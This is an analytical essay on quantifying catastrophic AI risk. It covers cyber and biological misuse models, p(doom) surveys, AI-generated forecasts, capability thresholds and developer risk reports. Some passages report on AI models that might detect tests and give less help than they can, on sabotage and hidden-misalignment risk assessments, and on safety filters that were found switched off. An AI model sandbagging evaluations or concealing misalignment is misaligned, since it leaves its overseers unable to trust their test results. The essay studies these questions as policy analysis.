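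This threshold uses a simulated network partly because Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best AI models. SaferAI's "current" case was an AI system that solved 55% of Cybench, and its future case was one that solved all of it. By July 2026, scores had reached about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench as saturated, though BountyBench was still far from saturated. A risk model built on benchmark scores needs new benchmarks and new expert estimates about as often as AI developers release much better systems.

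### Steps that succeed together

According to the workshop report, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps and there is an even chance that the AI model is skilled at this kind of work. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if the model is skilled and 10% of the time if it isn't. Each step therefore has a 50% chance of success overall, and an analyst who assumed independence would put the attack's chance of success at about 3%, when it is actually about 30%.

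SaferAI addresses this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded and given the AI model's benchmark score. In the example, the correct answers are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest, and multiplying them gives the right total. Each run of the simulation also takes all its inputs from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout that run. This mostly answers the objection mathematically, but the method now relies on experts to adjust for these conditions in their heads, which is difficult, and an expert who answers 50% for every step will still arrive at 3%.

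Jackson and other co-authors have proposed a more explicit solution: a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. Jackson's version is meant to represent the whole system, including defenses, and to give the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a level at which a regulator or company has said it will act. An analyst could add "the model is skilled" as a cause of all five steps, so experts wouldn't have to remember the connection.

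But a richer network needs many more estimates. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't include a loop, such as attackers responding to defenders who are responding to them. Even measuring the connections between pairs of inputs soon becomes a burden, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. Some workshop participants doubted that the poor data justified such detail, and the report warns that it may give "a false sense of accuracy".

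Anterola and colleagues used two methods to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, taken from SaferAI's ransomware model, gave 8.4%. In tests on a simulated network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, or 60%. The two attacks aren't identical, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, so neither figure is clearly wrong. But varying the probabilities of the two steps they considered most critical moved the 8.4% estimate only between about 5% and 12%, so a reader who took that range as the margin of error would not have expected 60%.

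They report the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% would make little difference to their verdict on public access, because the total would fall only from $68 billion to about $52 billion. But the estimated risk of serious intrusions would fall much more sharply, from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not produce a figure. There is at least some data on how often cybercriminals attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but effectively none for sophisticated biological attacks. Experts can give estimates, though nobody can use real attacks to correct them.

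Tests of AI models don't reliably show how much the models help attackers. A 2024 study by RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without language models. In later trials by Anthropic, participants with an AI model scored 1.82 times as high as those without one. With a newer model, the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The scores might also be too low if a model detected the test and gave less help than it could.

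The existing tests also measure knowledge better than hands-on skill. An attack requires both, so a large gain in knowledge may change little if most people still lack the skill. Anterola and colleagues say a threshold would need separate expert estimates for the hardest stages, which nobody has published in a suitable form. They also warn against multiplying the stages' probabilities too simply. If an attacker could get past one obstacle by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the combined chance would be 19%, and a model that included only one route would understate the risk.

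Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because under the rule Littlewood and Strigini use for software, 25 years without an attack would, taken alone, support an estimate of about a 4% chance of an attack in the following year.

In this case the modelers declined to give a number and explained what evidence they would need first, although critics sometimes assume that a modeler will always produce one if asked. The modelers deserve credit for this, but companies still have to decide how to release these AI models in the meantime.

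### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

Workshop participants also worried about what the models leave out. Nine cyber scenarios can't cover every attack, and an entirely new kind of attack has no baseline against which to measure an increase. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk, which are useful for comparing safeguards but less useful for showing that a product is safe.

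The total may not even be a lower bound, because some of SaferAI's assumptions push up the estimates for the included scenarios. Its researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders don't improve. No one knows whether these assumptions raise the total by more than the omitted scenarios lower it.

The most serious objection is that no catastrophic outcomes exist to test the models against. Three of the SaferAI researchers co-wrote the workshop report, which describes this as a fundamental problem and doesn't claim to solve it. Murray and colleagues reply that numerical predictions are still easier to refute than verbal ones. They say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no increase, people can review the model.

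Comparing observed damage with a baseline would reveal a tenfold increase in common crimes, but not the $68 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate, because that is about 14% of a baseline that could be off by a factor of five. Criminals rarely reveal whether they used AI, and as more of them use it, it will become harder to know what the damage would have been without it.

The workshop report suggests some internal checks, such as whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. It also argues that two models could give very different estimates of damage and still rank one safeguard above another, which may be all a company needs to know. SaferAI similarly says that its own results can help to set priorities and show the direction of a change. Those uses are more defensible than relying on the dollar figures. But in the two scenarios where risk fell,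 part of the fall came from narrower ranges and not from any judgment about AI, so readers need to know what caused a change before they rely on it.

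## Probabilities of AI catastrophe given without a model

Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk are a single number for the chance that AI kills everyone, often called p(doom). They have no inputs that a critic could dispute one at a time, as the misuse models do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put this chance at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

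Newspapers soon changed Hubinger's deadline. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved it to the next soccer World Cup. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years means a risk of about 4% by 2030.

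### The argument against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They republished the essay in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. In their view, a government that restricts what people can do, for example by banning the release of freely downloadable AI models, owes its citizens reasons that a reasonable skeptic could accept. They think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a good record of subjective forecasts.

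Induction requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have a good one, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

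Astronomers can use deduction to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any on record, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates the energy of an impact to its frequency and effects. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

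When a probability is given without a model, readers can judge it only by the forecaster's record, which is hard to check for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

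Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, one or two thousand questions would be enough under either rule. So a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But the questions would still have to be about events that can happen and be counted, and skill at forecasting those events might not carry over to extinction, as with seed questions.

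They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a government, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

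The essay's objection is narrower than its title might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think quantified forecasting is good in general, and Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel on AI that he considers extremely valuable. They favor forecasts of benchmark scores or effects on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record, and they don't object to companies using estimates of extinction risk privately.

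### Different questions behind the numbers

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel, whose survey of May and June 2026 is described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

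*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. If organizations added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

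A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a version of the question with no deadline, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

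The table compares these results with Hubinger's and those from a 2022 tournament. All the group figures are medians except the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top forecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
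| Delphi experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
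| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans killed | About 2036 | Above 10% |

The 21.5% and the 0.3% have almost the same deadline and differ by a factor of about 70, but they don't necessarily conflict. The panel's own experts went from 2% to 62% when the outcome became 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A $100 billion loss is also much more likely than a million deaths. If the Delphi experts added up losses over the five years, AI could meet the financial threshold for catastrophe by raising the cost of cybercrime about 4% above the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues start from. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described the 21.5% as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

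Nobody can combine the Delphi figures into a total either, because the categories overlap and a single AI-assisted pandemic could count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize beliefs, not real-world frequencies, that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

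Estimates also depend on assumptions about progress. The panel's experts gave a median probability of 1% for a catastrophe by 2050 if AI advances slowly until 2030, and 5% if it advances rapidly, to the point where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two people who agree about how dangerous such AI would be could therefore give quite different figures if they disagree about when it will arrive.

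Even so, people who answered the same question still disagreed a lot. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The panel's individual experts are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all its questions, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

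### Whether argument narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute designed that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether people would agree more after hearing each other's reasons. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including domain experts and superforecasters, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Few minds changed, even among the most active participants, according to the passage Narayanan and Kapoor quote from the tournament's report.

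In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

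The institute next looked for events that might settle some of the dispute sooner. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts drew up simple networks of nearer-term questions whose answers ought to change people's estimates of the long-term risk. This is a sensible way to make p(doom) estimates easier to check, because two people can agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, though they may not change their minds when it arrives.

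By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on them overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who used these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because forecasting experts usually beat domain experts. The result weakens that advice, though 38 short-term questions can't show which group's forecasts for 2100 are more accurate.

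If estimates converge in future, better evidence may not be the reason. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its published medians now give future forecasters an obvious starting figure. This is the anchoring problem again, and it would make the experts look more certain as a group when they had learned nothing new.

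### Forecasts made by AI models

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the institute, explains that the dashboard uses the median probability from four leading models. The institute started with two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). Their median probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

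The advantage of using models is that they can quickly answer hundreds of related questions, answer them again as news arrives, and estimate how their answers would change if AI progressed faster. Some of the questions are about smaller harms. Because people can observe these harms, Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones.

The 2050 figure depends a good deal on which models the institute includes. Opus 5's estimate was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the other two estimates must both have been at least 4.5%. Replacing either of those two models with one whose estimate was also 1.5% would cut the median to between 3% and 4.5%, even if nothing in the world had changed. Harford, writing shortly after the launch, gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%.

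To support the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute relies mainly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The test's questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like conflicts and share prices, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with top human forecasters.

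Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the market questions, where forecasters see the current market price before answering. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had done better than that price. A model could therefore score well by staying close to the market price. Human extinction has no useful price to copy, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

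*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists other gaps. It reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Nobody has shown that models forecast accurately over decades. Both human and AI forecasters have also done unusually badly on AI itself, underestimating its progress year after year. If that continues, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe might be too low as well, although faster progress could also bring better defenses.

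The models may also be repeating what people have written. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to be making independent judgments and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. The dashboard's models answer more exact questions and use current news, but they probably learned from the same published estimates.

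ForecastBench is good evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary events over weeks or months, but very weak evidence for the 6%, which depends on the same skill holding over 24 years and for an event unlike anything in the test.

### Replies from people who still want a number

Defenders answer, as they do for loss curves, that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must decide, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented on their essay that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and the reader objected that they can't be confident of this if nobody knows what the risk is.

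Another reply is that wide disagreement is informative. Even if a government can't use the average of informed people's estimates, it is relevant that they can't rule out a disaster. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so we learn little about the world from them. She may be right about any single estimate, but someone who claims to know that the risk is below one in a million also needs a reason, and neither the surveys nor the tournament provides one.

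Choosing a policy may also not require knowing which estimate is right. A commenter on a post by the writer Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is so high that people should try to reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. This is persuasive for cheap measures, and for anyone whose estimate falls in that range. It does little to settle the dispute in the 2023 collaboration, where the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% was far below 2%.

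In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but supports research on the problem anyway. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation doesn't require knowing the total risk, but it does require an estimate of how much the research would reduce it, which is at least as hard to check.

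Low estimates can be misused too. Another commenter on Hanania's post suggested that some forecasters expect little harm because they expect governments to step in. The expert panel's answers are consistent with this, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the panel's 2% partly reflects such restrictions, a government can't cite it as evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary.

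## Which decisions these estimates can support

A company can use a loss curve to decide whether a risk is low enough to accept or which of two safeguards to buy. Deciding whether to accept a risk often requires much more accuracy than choosing between safeguards. Suppose the company in the running example will accept at most a 0.5% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. The expert's original interval gives a 0.25% chance, which is within the limit. But if that interval has only a 50% chance of containing the loss, as typical hit rates suggest, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1.25%, far above the limit.

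Suppose the company can afford only one of two safeguards that cost the same. Stricter checks on new accounts would halve the chance of an attack, while faster warnings to victims would cut every loss by 20%. The table shows the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion.

| | Original interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Account checks | 0.125% | 0.625% |
| Faster warnings | 0.18% | 1.15% |

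The warnings lower the chance by about 29% with the original interval and about 8% with the widened one, so the account checks are the better choice in both cases. The company can be fairly confident about which safeguard to buy without knowing whether it would bring the risk under 0.5%.

The ranking survives because both safeguards act on the same attack. With p for the yearly chance of an attack and T(x) for the chance that an attack costs more than x, the chance of a loss above $1 billion is

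with account checks: (p / 2) × T($1 billion)

with faster warnings: p × T($1.25 billion)

since a loss has to start above $1.25 billion to stay above $1 billion after a 20% cut. An error in p changes both results by the same factor. The warnings would win only if T fell by more than half between $1 billion and $1.25 billion. For a lognormal with a median of $100 million, that requires a 90% interval of about $21 million to $470 million, or an even narrower one. The expert's original range would have to be much too wide, and experts usually err in the other direction.

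Missing scenarios also distort a ranking less than they distort a comparison with a limit. If the company has overlooked another kind of attack with a 0.3% yearly chance of costing more than $1 billion, its total chance of such a loss is about 0.55% even on the original curve, which puts it over the limit. But the account checks are still the better purchase, as long as neither safeguard affects the overlooked attack.

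The estimates can also support a claim about the level of risk if they are far enough from the limit. The company exceeds a limit of 0.1% on both curves and stays under a limit of 2% on both. Deciding whether to buy a safeguard at a given price takes more accurate estimates than ranking safeguards, but less accurate ones than declaring the total risk acceptable. The company only needs to know whether the safeguard is worth more than its price, which was easy to tell for the $500,000 safeguard and impossible for the $5 million one.

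### When a ranking fails

Some comparisons are as fragile as a claim of acceptable risk. Replace the warnings with an emergency plan that stops any attack from costing more than $1 billion, and compare the average yearly savings:

| True chance that the expert's range contains the loss | Saved by account checks | Saved by emergency plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.7 million | $2.9 million |
| 70% | $30 million | $45 million |

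Even mild overconfidence reverses the ranking of the plan and the checks. The plan saves money only on losses above $1 billion, where the curve depends mostly on the convention of assuming a lognormal distribution, while the checks save money on losses of every size. The company also has to choose its measure before comparing the two. If it cares only about the chance of losing more than $1 billion, the plan is better whatever the curve, because it eliminates that chance.

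A ranking can also fail because the effects of the safeguards are themselves estimates. On the original curve, the account checks have to prevent at least 29% of attacks to beat the warnings. The company can hire people to try to get past its checks, but it can't easily find out how many criminals would switch to a rival's model and carry out the attack anyway.

### Deciding when people dispute the probability

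The $5 million safeguard halves the chance of an attack, which some experts put at 1% and others at 9%. If the company weights the two figures equally and minimizes expected loss, it buys the safeguard, for an average gain of $1.7 million a year. If it thinks 1% is four times as likely as 9%, its estimate falls to 2.6%, the safeguard prevents only about $3.5 million in expected losses, and the company doesn't buy it. To use this rule, the company has to choose one set of weights, which is what the experts dispute.

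The company could instead plan for the worst plausible probability. At 9%, the safeguard prevents $12 million in losses, so the company buys it even if it gives that figure little weight. This rule needs only an upper limit, but someone has to decide what is plausible. If the limit rises from 9% to 20%, the most the company should pay rises from $12 million to $27 million. The rule also doesn't account for the money the company would waste if the true probability were 1%.

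Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed plan rather than a forecast. Analysts test the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They often score each plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best choice for those conditions. Buying the safeguard has a regret of $3.7 million if the chance is 1%, and not buying it has a regret of $7.0 million if the chance is 9%. A company that wants to minimize its largest possible regret therefore buys the safeguard, however it weights the two experts.

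That avoids the dispute over weights but not the dispute over ranges. If the expert with the higher estimate had said 6%, the largest regret from not buying would be $3.0 million, and the company would not buy. An analyst who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which futures to include. The method is more useful for improving the options than for choosing between fixed ones. For instance, it might lead the company to negotiate a one-year contract and renew it only if attempted attacks increased.

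*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that EU regulators have long used the precautionary principle to justify preventive measures under scientific uncertainty, though still on the basis of a risk assessment. A precautionary rule needs a credible account of how the harm could happen, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend and can support both sides of a decision. For example, withholding an AI model that finds software flaws might prevent a large attack, or it might leave hospitals and power companies with flaws they would otherwise have fixed.

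### The estimates inside a capability threshold

Many AI developers avoid all of these rules by testing what a model can do, and adding safeguards or stopping if it passes a capability threshold. Test results are much easier to obtain than probabilities of catastrophe. But a developer that releases every model just below the threshold has decided that the risk from those models is acceptable. If it would accept at most a 0.5% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion, it has assumed, perhaps without knowing it, that such a model would lead to an attack at most one year in ten on the original curve, or one year in fifty on the widened one.

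Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that thresholds set without risk estimates can allow more risk from some dangers than from others, so that a company spends heavily on one danger and neglects another. They also found that companies mostly set thresholds by asking whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to. A threshold set this way can be too strict if few criminals want to use the capability or if there are good defenses against it.

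A threshold's wording can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups make them. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already did so if the wording was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about. By July it had changed the threshold to whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer, but a company has a good deal of freedom if it can rewrite a threshold after its models arguably cross it.

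Companies also differ in which test results trigger action under their policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no action under that policy, though the company could still act for other reasons.

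### Limits in other industries

Some regulators set limits directly on risk. Koessler and colleagues describe the British nuclear industry's rule, under which a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth.

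Two limits make a verdict less sensitive to error. If the company in the running example had an upper limit of 2% and a lower limit of 0.1%, both 0.25% and 1.25% would fall between them, so it would get the same instruction on either curve. It couldn't claim that its work was finished, because it would still have to decide which safeguards were worth their cost, which brings back the problem of the $5 million safeguard.

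Regulators' limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The scope of a limit also matters. American regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Without a combined limit, an AI developer could divide its risk into many small scenarios and keep each one under the limit.

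For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release on their own. An estimate above the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. If an estimate could be either 0.25% or 1.25%, and the verdict depends on which, it is a good reason to examine the model more closely but a weak basis for approving or banning it.

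### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the first impact assessment to the European Commission's later guidelines. Some legal scholars also doubt that anyone can quantify harm to a fundamental right, such as the right to a fair trial. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, accepts both quantitative and qualitative estimates.

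California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, specifies the size of a catastrophe but not an acceptable probability. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a common standard. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of penalties by committing to less in its framework.

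### How developers describe risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. None of its capability thresholds gives a maximum probability. The company promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each danger and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment.

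Anthropic states its headline risk conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, it called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

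OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report whether a model has reached a threshold. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk for biological weapons as a precaution, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to a quantity, "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google DeepMind doesn't specify how much is too much.

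Outside reviewers can challenge a risk rating even when it is given in words rather than as a percentage. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating for sabotage but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about what the model can do, but by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a few weeks without a major incident support, by themselves, only even odds of a few more. In a separate review that May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

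### Whether to require numbers from developers

Readers can't tell how large the change from "very low" to "low" was. The risk could have risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 2%. They also can't compare one company's "low" with another's. Budescu's volunteers took "very unlikely" to mean about 33% when they saw no numbers, which is presumably not what a developer means when it uses the phrase about a catastrophe.

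Verbal estimates also make it hard to check how a developer combines its evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". It supports this with several weaker claims, including that the training process was "somewhat unlikely" to produce such a problem and that the problem is "unlikely" given the company's test results. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that the problem exists, and that a test never gives a false alarm but misses a real problem 20% of the time. After a clean test, the chance is about 2%. If the test instead misses the problem 80% of the time because the model can often tell that it is being tested, the chance is still about 8%. The report lists such awareness among its limitations. A reader who knew the assumed miss rate could judge whether "very unlikely" was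 a fair conclusion.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can divide its safety budget among different dangers by measuring them in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A risk limit announced in advance also makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable.

But a limit gives the company a reason to report a low estimate, as capital rules did for banks. Koessler and colleagues warn that a calculation can give the chosen result an "added veneer of plausibility", and that regulators may have to make their own estimates to check it. Gasiola and colleagues call a similar problem "risk hacking". Under the AI Act, a provider whose product falls in a high-risk category can escape that classification by judging that the product poses no significant risk. Letting providers decide how to calculate the risk therefore invites them to choose a convenient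 method.

There is also no agreed method to require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that existing standards were written mostly for narrower kinds of AI. If one company used a panel of people to make its estimates and another used a language model, their figures could differ tenfold for that reason alone, and ranking the companies by those figures would be misleading.

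A calculation would miss some of the largest errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An expert estimating the risk during that time would probably have assumed the filters were on. The same mistake would have undermined a verbal rating, so this is a stronger argument for inspecting safeguards than for avoiding numbers.

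The two sides are partly arguing about different requirements. Most of the objections apply to a rule that lets a company release a model if its estimated risk is below a limit. They are much weaker against a rule that requires the company to publish its estimates, with ranges and sources, and to state what range of probabilities it means by "low". The company would have less reason to understate the risk if a low estimate could not by itself secure approval. It might still do so to avoid bad publicity, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that risk reports still rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

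Koessler and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by having different outside assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate. Each assessor would need to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded. Otherwise, multiplying the estimates together could give a result that is far too low, as in the five-step attack.

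Regulators could start with the numbers developers can measure best, such as how often a filter misses a harmful request or how many testers get past an account check. These numbers would help a company choose between two safeguards, and a regulator could repeat the tests. They wouldn't establish that the total risk was below 0.5%.
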